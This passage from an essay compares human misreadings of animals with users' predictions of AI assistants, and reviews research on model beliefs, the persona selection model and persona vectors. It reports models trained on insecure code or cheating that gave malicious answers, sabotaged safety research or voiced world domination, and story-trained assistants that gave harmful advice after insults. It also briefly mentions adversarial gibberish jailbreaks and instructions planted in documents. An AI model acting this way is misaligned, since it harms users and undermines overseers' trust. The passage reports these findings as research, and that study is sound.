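Owners said "eaten" for 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten and for 26 of the 48 that had not, so they were right half the time. Visible evidence made no reliable difference. The result may not hold in every home, because a stranger stayed with the dog and might have made it forget the command. When a dog hesitated, the experimenter sometimes tapped beside the food, which the dog could have taken as permission. Ostojić and colleagues suggest repeating the test with an automatic device.

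Together, the experiments indicate that the owners in Hecht's study were mostly right for a reason they may not have recognised. They probably relied on what they knew of their dog's habits but thought they were reading its face. As long as the habits hold, such an owner has no reason to doubt this theory. It would fail with a dog they had just met, or the first time an obedient dog steals.

A dog's surroundings can also influence how people read it. Molinaro and Wynne (2025), in *Paw-spective shift*, cite an earlier finding that people's judgements of a dog's emotions depended more on the situation than on the dog's behaviour. In their own experiments, they showed viewers pictures meant to change their mood, then video clips edited so that only the dog was visible. Pictures of people, objects and landscapes changed the viewers' mood but not their ratings of the dogs. In a second experiment,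 the pictures showed dogs, and viewers who had seen the cheerful ones rated the dogs in the clips as sadder.

The harm done by misreading a dog's "guilty look" depends on what the owner has to decide. One decision is whether to keep scolding. In Hecht's survey, 59.2% of the owners who saw guilt in their dogs said the look led them to scold less. An owner who recognised the same posture as fear or appeasement would also have a reason to stop. Both interpretations then lead to the same action, so the owner loses almost nothing by relying on the false one. The owners reported their own behaviour and were not observed at home, but their answers suggest that the misreading helps reduce conflict with their dogs.

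Reading a dog's guilty look as a confession is useless for finding the culprit. In a home with two dogs, the guilty-looking one may be the one whose owner is angry with it. This reading can also do harm when the owner wants to prevent the next offence. Hecht argues in Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion* that owners who see a confession stop looking for the cause, such as boredom, anxiety or a change of routine. Scolding long after the event seldom improves the behaviour, and she warns that it can leave a confused dog alternating between destruction and appeasement.

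### Threat faces that look like kisses

Barbary macaques live in Morocco, Algeria and Gibraltar, where tourists often try to feed or touch them. Some of their expressions resemble human ones but mean something else. In one threat face, the monkey stares with raised eyebrows and pushes its rounded lips forward. A macaque baring its teeth can look like it is smiling, but this expression accompanies fear or submission.

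Maréchal, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based human perception of facial expressions in Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus)*, asked 124 people to judge 16 photographs of macaque faces, four for each of four emotional states. Thirty-four were novices who had never worked with monkeys or apes. Another 46 novices first studied six labelled pictures that explained the expressions, as a notice board at a tourist site might. The other 44 were experts who had worked with macaques for at least two months. The table shows how each group read the threat faces. The rows do not quite add up to 100% because a few answers fitted none of the categories.

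| | Aggressive (correct) | Distressed | Friendly | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 39.0% | 21.3% | 15.4% | 22.1% |
| Shown labelled pictures | 48.4% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 4.9% |
| Experts | 78.4% | 13.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |

Novices mistook a threatening face for a friendly or neutral one 37.5% of the time, compared with 20.7% for people who had seen the labelled pictures and 6.8% for experts. But the pictures only reduced how often people mistook a threat for a neutral face. People who had studied them still mistook a threat for friendliness about as often as novices did, which is probably the more dangerous error because it encourages people to approach. A few minutes of instruction seems to have taught people that the expression wasn't neutral, but not reliably that it was a threat.

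Mistaking a friendly monkey for an aggressive one is less dangerous than the reverse. Novices misread 28.7% of the friendly faces this way, but a tourist who keeps away from a friendly monkey misses only a close encounter.

Even the experts identified only 36.4% of the friendly faces and mistook more than half for distress. Maréchal and colleagues think the use of still photographs may partly explain this, because the friendly expression involves chewing movements and lip-smacking. People might therefore do better with live monkeys than the figures suggest. No one in the study had to decide whether to approach an animal, so it doesn't show how often misreading leads to injury.

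The only evidence about the consequences of such misreadings is anecdotal. Maréchal often heard tourists in Morocco say that a monkey had blown them a kiss when it was threatening them. Many tourists copied the expression, and the encounter generally ended with the monkey attacking or leaving.

The tourists and the dog owners both made the mistake of responding to a human-looking posture or face as they would to a person. People tend to go easier on someone who looks sorry, which happens to suit a frightened dog. They also return kisses, but a macaque probably sees the returned kiss as a threat. An anthropomorphic model therefore affects how people respond to an animal as well as how they interpret it, and whether the response suits the animal may be largely a matter of luck.

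### False alarms and the animals that hear them

Some animals profit directly from a listener's mistake, though dogs and macaques don't appear to benefit from being misread in these ways. Fork-tailed drongos, birds of the Kalahari Desert, follow foraging animals such as meerkats and birds called pied babblers. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives an alarm call and the other animals run for cover. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give the alarm with no predator in sight and take the food that the frightened animal drops. Drongos get 23% of their food, by weight, from this kind of theft.

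In *Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos*, Flower (2014) describes 688 attempted thefts by 64 wild drongos and two playback experiments on babblers. Drongos have their own alarm calls and also copy those of other species. In the first experiment, 20 babblers took longer to return to their food after a copied alarm than after a drongo's own alarm, whether the copied call was a babbler's or a starling's. In the second, 22 babblers heard three alarms at intervals of 20 minutes. They responded less to the third alarm if it was the same type as the first two, but as strongly as at first if it was a different type.

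Wild drongos take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts to steal from the same target as before, they changed their call about three-quarters of the time, and they were more likely to change it if the last attempt had failed. After a failure, changing the call also made the next attempt more likely to succeed.

A babbler that flees a false alarm loses its meal, but heeding drongos' alarms still seems to benefit babblers overall. When a drongo is on guard, its companions spend less time watching for danger and find more food. Flower's team did not calculate whether babblers would do better by ignoring drongos altogether, but the benefit of real warnings helps to explain why they keep listening to birds that steal their food.

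Siberian jays respond more selectively. They live in small groups on territories where they hide food for the winter, and neighbours who come to steal it sometimes give the warning call for a perched hawk when there is none. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded hawk warnings to breeding jays that were feeding alone in northern Sweden. In one experiment, 12 jays heard a bird that had lived in their group two to five years earlier and, on another day, a stranger from at least 6 km away. In another, the researchers compared the calls of neighbours with those of strangers, using 28 pairs of breeders from adjacent territories.

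| Caller | Average time until the jay left the food | Average time until it returned |
|---|---|---|
| No call (baseline) | 45.1 s | 68.0 s |
| Former group member | 0.3 s | 437.2 s |
| Stranger (first experiment) | 9.2 s | 183.6 s |
| Neighbour | 20.1 s | 193.0 s |
| Stranger (second experiment) | 15.2 s | 131.7 s |

Jays meet their neighbours about once a day, so familiarity cannot explain the fast responses. Cunha and Griesser attribute them to past cooperation. Members of a group depend on the same food and territory and have little reason to deceive each other, while neighbours compete for both. The researchers observed a false hawk call about every five days but a perched hawk only about once every eight and a half months, or roughly fifty false calls for every hawk. Even so, the jays left the food sooner when they heard calls from neighbours or strangers than when they heard nothing.

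This distrust has exceptions. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with young birds fled at once when they heard a stranger's call. Cunha and Griesser suggest that adults respond to every such call in front of juveniles because the young learn about predators by watching them. If so, intruders' false alarms may still work, which would help explain why intruders keep giving them.

Tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina give a call known as a "hiccup" when they see a wild cat or a snake. Low-ranking monkeys also deceive members of their own group by giving it when dominant ones are monopolising food. Some listeners run, leaving the food to the caller. But in earlier experiments with bananas on hanging platforms, listeners ignored 70.5% of these false calls.

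Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, asked whether listeners could hear that a call was false. They measured 28 features of the calls. After accounting for differences between individual callers, they could match calls to their causes only 37% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They then played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food. The monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and to 10 of 12 calls that other monkeys had given to predators, mostly models. They would probably have ignored the same false alarms while competing for bananas, so their reaction seems to depend on the situation rather than the sound.

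Near contested food, the capuchins were less likely to run from an alarm but looked around for danger about as often as they did elsewhere. Looking takes little energy and lets a monkey keep its place at the food. The monkey can therefore watch for a real predator without giving up the food to a caller whose alarm is false.

### What the receivers' defences depend on

These listeners protect themselves by knowing the source, weighing the context and trusting a signal less after it has failed. Each defence depends on something a deceiver might change.

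Knowing who is calling works for jays because they have a history of shared interests with the former companions whose voices they recognise. How they recognise those voices is uncertain. They might remember individual voices or trust calls that sound like their own, since birds that have lived together call more alike. The second method would be easier to exploit, because any bird that learned the group's sound would pass as a friend. Flower's team similarly suggests that victims able to recognise an individual drongo could judge it by all its past calls, whichever call it used, and that drongos might in turn evolve ways to disguise who is calling.

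Context helps capuchins because contested food is a visible sign that a caller has something to gain. The defence is weaker where the motive is hidden, and it is risky even where it works, because a snake may appear near the bananas. Low-ranking monkeys give many false alarms but are also often among the first to detect a predator, so always ignoring them would be a serious risk.

Trusting a sound less after a false alarm is the defence that takes the least knowledge, and drongos defeat it by changing the sound. The babblers had learned to discount only a particular sound. A babbler that understood that a single bird was making all these noises to get its food would not need to learn about each noise separately. That understanding would help it most when the drongo tried something new.

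Neither these deceptions nor the defences against them prove that one animal understands another's mind. A drongo could switch calls by following a simple rule, such as changing a call that has just failed. Some researchers take flexible deception as evidence that an animal can attribute mental states to others, but Flower's team cautions that different mechanisms may produce similar behaviour in different species. It is also unclear whether capuchins interpret an alarm differently near food or pay less attention to all calls while competing for it.

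### Limits of the comparison with AI

These studies don't measure how often people misread an AI assistant. The novices' error rate of 37.5% comes from still photographs of one species, and the dog owners' chance result comes from one question about a piece of food. The direction of the error may also differ. An assistant's apology resembles a human apology because the model learned from text that people wrote, whereas the resemblance between a macaque's threat face and a kiss did not come from copying people. That could make the ordinary human reading more accurate for assistants than for monkeys, but the closer resemblance could also make mistakes harder to notice.

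The animals' defences may not work for AI users either. Trust in a familiar source, like the jay's, can go out of date when a company replaces the model. A capuchin can see the bananas, but a user often cannot see that someone else has planted instructions in a document the assistant is reading. Because animals cannot explain themselves in words, these studies also don't show how far to believe an assistant's explanations of itself.

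The experiments on the guilty look offer a way to investigate such questions. Horowitz had shown how hard it is to judge by appearances. Ostojić and colleagues decided which dogs would eat, which let them find out how little the owners could tell. Researchers can similarly control what information a language model receives, predict what a person with the corresponding beliefs would do, and check whether the model does the same.

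## Behavioural tests: do attributed beliefs predict what models do?

A user who says that an assistant thinks a patient is ill is making a prediction that researchers can check. If the model has something like that belief, it should give the illness a high probability, recommend a test and accept a bet on the illness at suitable odds. If these answers are unrelated, the word "thinks" doesn't help predict the next one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this kind of check on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra.

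### Sixteen questions about each case

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, each case was the profile of an American patient, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. Each case was the transcript, up to some point, of a game between language models, limited to what one innocent player could see. The unknown fact was whether a specific one of the other players was a werewolf. In the third, the model read a description of a social-science experiment and had to forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

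The model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain request, and the other 12 came in three framings. For example, the model might read:

- that it should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
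- that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one;
- that a bet gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not.

These are the same decision for anyone who wants the best average result. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet has a positive expected value when 4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 20%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no question *j*, they used the formula

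logit Pr(yes to question *j*, given *z*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*)

Pr is the probability that the model answers yes. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below it. α*ⱼ* measures how inclined the model is to say yes to question *j* in general. β*ⱼ* measures how strongly its answer depends on the belief, and must be positive so that a stronger belief makes a yes more likely. The model's threshold for the question is the value of *z* at which it is equally likely to say yes or no, which occurs when logit(*z*) = −α*ⱼ*/β*ⱼ*.

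Suppose the threshold is 20%. With β = 1, the model answers yes 31% of the time when its degree of belief is 10%, and 63% of the time when it is 30%. With β = 3, the figures are 8% and 83%, which is closer to a firm rule.

The formula is deliberately simple, because a complicated enough rule linking *z* to the answers could encode any pattern of answers in a single number, and a good fit would then prove nothing. Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the probabilities a model reports scatter around *z*, so that *z* can be interpreted as a probability. Neither adding a second hidden number nor allowing more flexible curves improved the predictions.

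They fitted the formula to most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they gave their program only some of the model's answers, and it estimated *z* from those and predicted the rest. It first predicted the 13 decisions from the three statements of likelihood, then the statements from the decisions.

### How well one number predicts

The study scored these predictions in two ways. The concordance index is how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and perfect predictions score 1. R² compares the predictions' squared errors with those from always guessing the average answer to the question. It is 0% if the predictions are no better than that and 100% if they are perfect.

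For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² was about 60% to 90%. Weaker models scored much lower. Their yes answers became more frequent as *z* rose, but the relationship was noisy.

These scores don't measure whether the beliefs are true. A model that rated every healthy patient as ill and every ill patient as healthy could get a perfect score if its decisions followed its ratings. The study therefore supports using attributed beliefs to predict what a model will recommend, but not using them to learn about the patient.

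Smolin and Wilder also tested a modest distribution shift. They fitted the formula without one framing, one domain or both, then used it to predict decisions of the kind they had left out. The program could no longer fit a separate threshold for each question, so it started from the threshold the instructions implied. For the most capable models, concordance was still close to 1 and R² was roughly 60% to 80%. Accuracy fell much further for weaker models.

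One reason is that weaker models respond to how a decision is framed as well as to its stakes. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision presented in another form. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the study compares in detail.

With the best models, a user may not need to ask 16 questions. One request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the program got from all the other answers together. But the answer may apply only to the conversation in which the model gave it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.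 A user who opens a new chat therefore has less reason to expect a similar answer than someone who asks a colleague the same question a day later, when nothing has happened in between.

### Where stated confidence and action come apart

Other researchers treat a model's confidence as genuine and test whether it acts as someone with that confidence should. Their results are often much less favourable.

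Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They measured how likely each model considered various future events, using its stated probabilities or the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, then gave it an imaginary $100 to bet on the same events at a prediction market's odds. Every model bet on the side favoured by its measured belief at most 79% of the time in every version of the test, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a coin toss, so the task was not too hard for them.

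However, each model's bets were fairly consistent, mostly taking the same sides under two different instructions about how to value money. One possible explanation is that the betting question displayed the market's odds. A person who saw those odds might reasonably revise their estimate, although the instructions stressed that the models should bet on their own beliefs.

The same models acted somewhat more in line with their confidence when they could look up trivia answers with a reliable search tool. Most searched more often when they were less confident, but the link was only moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was close to zero. Pal and colleagues also told the models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to defend confident answers and give up doubtful ones, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. Across all the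 experiments, models whose confidence better matched their accuracy were hardly more likely to act on that confidence.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models the option of not answering. A correct answer gained 1 point, a wrong one lost a stated penalty λ, and abstaining scored 0. Answering pays on average only if the model's confidence is at least

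λ / (1 + λ)

This threshold is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. But the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. The table gives results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the formula to its stated confidence.

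| | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score from applying the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |

The scores in the last column are still negative because the models were overconfident, but they are much better than the models' own scores. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little. If a user learns that GPT-5 mini is 67% sure and expects it not to answer when a mistake would be heavily penalised, the user will usually be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports some contrary evidence.

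The difference from Smolin and Wilder's results is partly due to the choice of models, because the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were also inconsistent. But DeepSeek V3.2 was in both studies. The questions also differed. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer everything, and the kidney, Werewolf and forecasting questions never let them decline. In Smolin and Wilder's main test, a program also learned each question's threshold from examples. A model that consistently used the wrong threshold would still have been easy for that program to predict, but not for a user who assumed the model's threshold would follow the stakes.

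*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical decisions, falls between these results. Wilder is also an author of this study. It tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. Each model gave a probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability included everything the model had picked up about the patient, the decision would give no further information about whether the patient was ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision did give further information, so it reflected something about the patient that the stated probability left out.

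For most of the models, the omission was small. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions also tended to change in the expected direction as the stated probability rose. Only Llama 4 Scout on children with fever clearly broke this pattern.

A model's stated confidence and its actions can also agree when both are mistaken. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game with hidden information in which a language model stated its beliefs about the hidden part separately from making its moves. Of the 62 captures it made with high stated confidence, it was right in only 1. Its confidence fitted its moves but would have badly misled anyone who relied on it as evidence about the game.

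### A fitted program in place of a user

Before the test, the predictor in Smolin and Wilder had data on the same model's answers to the same 16 questions in up to 320 other cases, an advantage that users lack. But it used only a degree of belief, whereas people, as Andrews argues, also draw on traits, roles and past behaviour. Only experiments on people can show how well ordinary users predict models.

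The program's task was also narrow, since every case depended on one yes-or-no fact and had no follow-up. Much of what people ask of assistants, such as redrafting a letter or planning a holiday over a long conversation, does not obviously depend on any single number.

One-off questions also don't show how a belief will change. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a stricter requirement, that someone who attributes beliefs to a system should also be able to attribute the correctly revised beliefs after it receives new information. Beliefs are revised correctly if they follow Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities from evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models did not follow the rule accurately when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The probabilities a model gave in separate conversations often contradicted each other,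 though stronger models were mostly consistent within one conversation.

Finally, nobody tried to make the predictions fail. Some players in the Werewolf transcripts lie, but no one chose cases or wordings to make a model's decisions conflict with its inferred belief. The high scores are therefore evidence about familiar situations and modest distribution shifts, and they do not measure worst-case regret.

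### Whether good prediction amounts to belief

According to interpretationism, a user who says that a highly capable model "thinks" Jamie is the werewolf may be saying something literally true. This philosophical view holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The view sets no conditions on what happens inside the system. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) think it reasonable to give interpretationism some credence, though they do not claim that it is correct.

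Dennett defends a version of this view in *True Believers*. His earlier paper, *Intentional Systems* (1971), puts more weight on the observer. There, whether something counts as an intentional system depends on who is predicting it and how. By that wording, a model might count as a believer for a fitted program but not for a user whose predictions keep failing.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* argues that successful prediction is not enough to make an intentional account true. Its example is a thermostat, which we can describe as doing what it can to keep a room close to 68°F. But a single physical rule, that the switch closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F, also predicts this behaviour. The paper concludes that when one physical account explains everything the intentional account explains, the intentional account is false. By this standard, it would be false to attribute beliefs to a hospital's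 risk calculator with a fixed cut-off, although the calculator could score perfectly on a test like Smolin and Wilder's. The argument is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has a comparably short physical rule for its answers about kidneys, werewolves and survey experiments.

Other philosophers think that having beliefs requires suitable inner states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both inner representations and dispositions to act. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for representations strong but doubt that these amount to full beliefs, partly because models' answers change with the wording of the question. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the objection about wording for the most capable models.

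Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards that an inner state should meet to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it tracks what is true.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, so that a model doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
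- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

They accept that many theories of belief require no such state, and that people successfully attributed beliefs to each other long before anyone could look inside a brain. They argue for looking inside language models on practical grounds, because when they wrote, models' behaviour provided little evidence, while researchers could inspect and alter every number inside an open model. In early attempts that Millière and Buckner describe, programs trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

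For an interpretationist, then, attributing beliefs to the most capable models in these domains is not an error. The attribution can't be mechanistically wrong, because it makes no claim about how the model produces its answers. Claims that the user adds can be wrong, such as the idea that the model reached its view of the patient in the way a doctor would. Attributing stable beliefs to the weakest models is a mistake even for an interpretationist, because these models' answers are inconsistent. For someone who requires inner states, "the model thinks the patient is ill" could be false even if every prediction based on it came true, and no number of behavioural tests would settle whether it was true.

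The philosopher David Chalmers takes a middle position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes models as having "quasi-beliefs". Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that a quasi-belief is exactly what an interpretationist calls a belief, but without the claim that this is what belief really is. A user who means only this doesn't contradict the inner-state view. Many people probably mean more, though. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that even scientists who attribute degrees of confidence to models generally mean it literally.

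The user's regret does not depend on which view is right, since people who make the same predictions will act the same way. The dispute matters more in practice where nobody has tested the predictions. Evidence that a model uses the same inner state across many tasks would give some reason to expect consistent answers in a new task. A record of good predictions gives less reason, because it could come from separate habits that happened to agree in the cases tested. Smolin and Wilder warn against assuming that models form beliefs, respond to evidence or carry beliefs into new situations by the mechanisms people use.

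## Training and interpretability studies: does the assistant behave like a character?

A language model works very differently from a person, so it is puzzling that treating it as one can predict anything. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests a reason. All three authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they credit the idea to several earlier writers.

Much of the text a network learns to predict in the first stage of training is about people, so predicting it well takes some grasp of what people know, want and tend to do. Before post-training, the network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. In its completion, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to produce in this way "personas".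 They include real people, fictional ones and the robots of science fiction.

A chat product presents each conversation to the network as a script, with turns for the user and for a character called the Assistant. The network generates the Assistant's lines. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines this character, for instance by making it more knowledgeable and helpful, but the network still generates a character afterwards.

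It would then be reasonable to anthropomorphize the Assistant but not the network. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares this to discussing Hamlet's psychology although Hamlet isn't real. A user who pictures a helpful, rather careful person is wrong about the network but may be roughly right about the character. Since the user sees little except the character's lines, this would explain why the picture predicts well. It would also favour predictions based on traits and roles, which Andrews thinks people mostly rely on.

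Marks and colleagues think post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants rather than one consistent character, and that the content of a conversation narrows the range further. They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

The theory treats each training example as a piece of evidence. Given a request *x* and a reply *y*, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would answer *x* with *y*, and they expect training on the pair to make the Assistant more like that character. If the Assistant could be either malicious or conscientious, Bayes' rule gives

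new odds of malicious = old odds × Pr(*y* given *x*, malicious) / Pr(*y* given *x*, conscientious)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of malice start at 1 to 99 and the reply contains a security flaw that the user didn't ask for. A malicious programmer might write such a reply half of the time and a conscientious one 1% of the time. One example then multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%, and a second example raises it to about 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at about 1%.

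Training doesn't literally make this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think a strict view of training as Bayesian updating goes somewhat beyond the evidence. But the calculation suggests that the same code could have very different effects depending on what the user asked for.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the reply contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, some of them about harming or ruling over people. The original model gave none. The team then rewrote the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class, but kept the replies the same. A model trained on this version did not show the broad misconduct.

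Anthropic reports the same pattern in Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented this. Anthropic compares the difference to that between a child learning to bully and one learning to play a bully in a school play.

In hindsight, the persona selection model can explain other results that few users would have predicted. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. Someone who used those bird names would probably have lived then.

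### Traits picked up from stories

Later experiments test the theory against results that weren't available when it was proposed. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters, each presented as a reply to a user's request for a story. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character gives good advice until someone insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone.

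Another model then played a user seeking advice in 12 situations that the stories hadn't covered. The trained assistant never gave harmful advice when this user stayed polite, but it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it gave safe advice at first, then recommended bypassing the breaker after a rude message.

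Even a character's unspoken preference could pass to the Assistant. The researchers trained another model, Kimi K2.6, on stories in which a character's body language showed a dislike of spreadsheets, although the character never mentioned it and gave good advice about them. Before this training, the model chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 36% of the time. The figure was 16% afterwards, and 66% after training on stories about a character who liked spreadsheets.

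The Assistant was more likely to pick up habits from characters that resembled it. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the Assistant mentioned bees about 50% of the time in that situation and crows about 10%. Instructing it to be dismissive reversed the pattern. The Assistant also picked up habits more often from characters with, for example, a Yale sweatshirt than from otherwise identical characters with the logo of a less prestigious university (49.6% against 21.7%), a preference nobody would notice from talking to it.

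This selectiveness fits the idea that the network treats the Assistant as one character among others. However, *Story Imprinting* suggests the results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contained no AIs. The school-play comparison seems to raise a further difficulty, since writing a story on request is weak evidence about the writer's character. By the reasoning that explains the insecure code, these stories should have changed the Assistant little.

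A polite user would have found the sabotaging assistant reliable in every conversation and had no reason to expect trouble on the day they lost their temper. Thinking of the assistant as a person might have helped a little, since people do sometimes take revenge for an insult, but it would have given the user no warning about the bees.

### Character traits inside the network

Interpretability research looks for the internal activity that produces a model's behaviour. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues had models answer the same questions with instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and with instructions to avoid it. They call the average difference in internal activity between the two sets of answers the trait's persona vector. Adding the vector to a model's activity brings out the trait. Instructions, examples in the conversation and training data can all shift the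 activity in the vector's direction. Training that changes the Assistant's character therefore seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms as an instruction to play a role.

Miles Wang and colleagues' *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of the insecure-code effect, points to the same conclusion. It identified the pattern in GPT-4o's activity that most strongly controlled the broad misconduct. Strengthening the pattern made the misconduct worse, and weakening it reduced the misconduct. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training brought out a type of character the network had already learned.

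In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues compared the internal activity of models playing many different characters and found a direction in that activity that corresponds to how much a character resembles the Assistant. The default Assistant is at one end, near helpful, professional human types. The same direction exists in the networks before post-training. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant's end can make a model stop identifying itself as an AI.

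Lu and colleagues found that even without tampering, emotional conversations and some others can make the activity drift away from the Assistant's end, and that the model then behaves less like the Assistant. This complicates the test for a distribution shift. When someone who has used an assistant at work for a year turns to it in grief, the situation is new, and the character they know may also change during the conversation.

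The Assistant has a special status among the roles a model plays, though. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and found that its other roles grew more distinct from the Assistant across successive layers, but that the Assistant could return in the middle of a role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing their own text, and suggests that they are actually recognising the Assistant.

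Marks and colleagues warn that patterns a network learned from human writing may be easier for researchers to interpret than patterns that post-training created. If so, internal evidence of this kind makes assistants look more human than they are.

### Behaviour that fits no character

Assistants sometimes behave unlike any person. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user the sum was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers who can inspect a network's weights can search for near-gibberish strings that make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

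Marks and colleagues reply that these are probably flaws in how the network portrays the character. If someone in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, but is portraying a character either way. By this account, the network gets the decimals wrong because of its own limitations, and the gibberish disrupts its portrayal of the Assistant much as drink might disrupt an author's. The theory would be weakened if the text had some other function, such as carrying a coded message in its digits.

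This is a fair reply about the decimals, and it is testable, because a fault of ability should appear whichever character the network is writing and should fade as networks improve. The contradiction about 3 + 5 is harder to explain by lack of ability, since the network could plainly do the sum. Marks and colleagues suggest that it was combining two ideas of the Assistant, as knowledgeable and as inclined to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. If lack of ability, clashing traits and damaged rendering are all available as explanations, it is hard to think of a strange answer that would count against the theory.

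The theory's more specific predictions can fail. For example, the theory would have been hard to defend if asking for insecure code had made no difference. But most of the results that Marks and colleagues cite were known before they wrote, and explaining a known result is easier than predicting a new one. They themselves call for more testable predictions.

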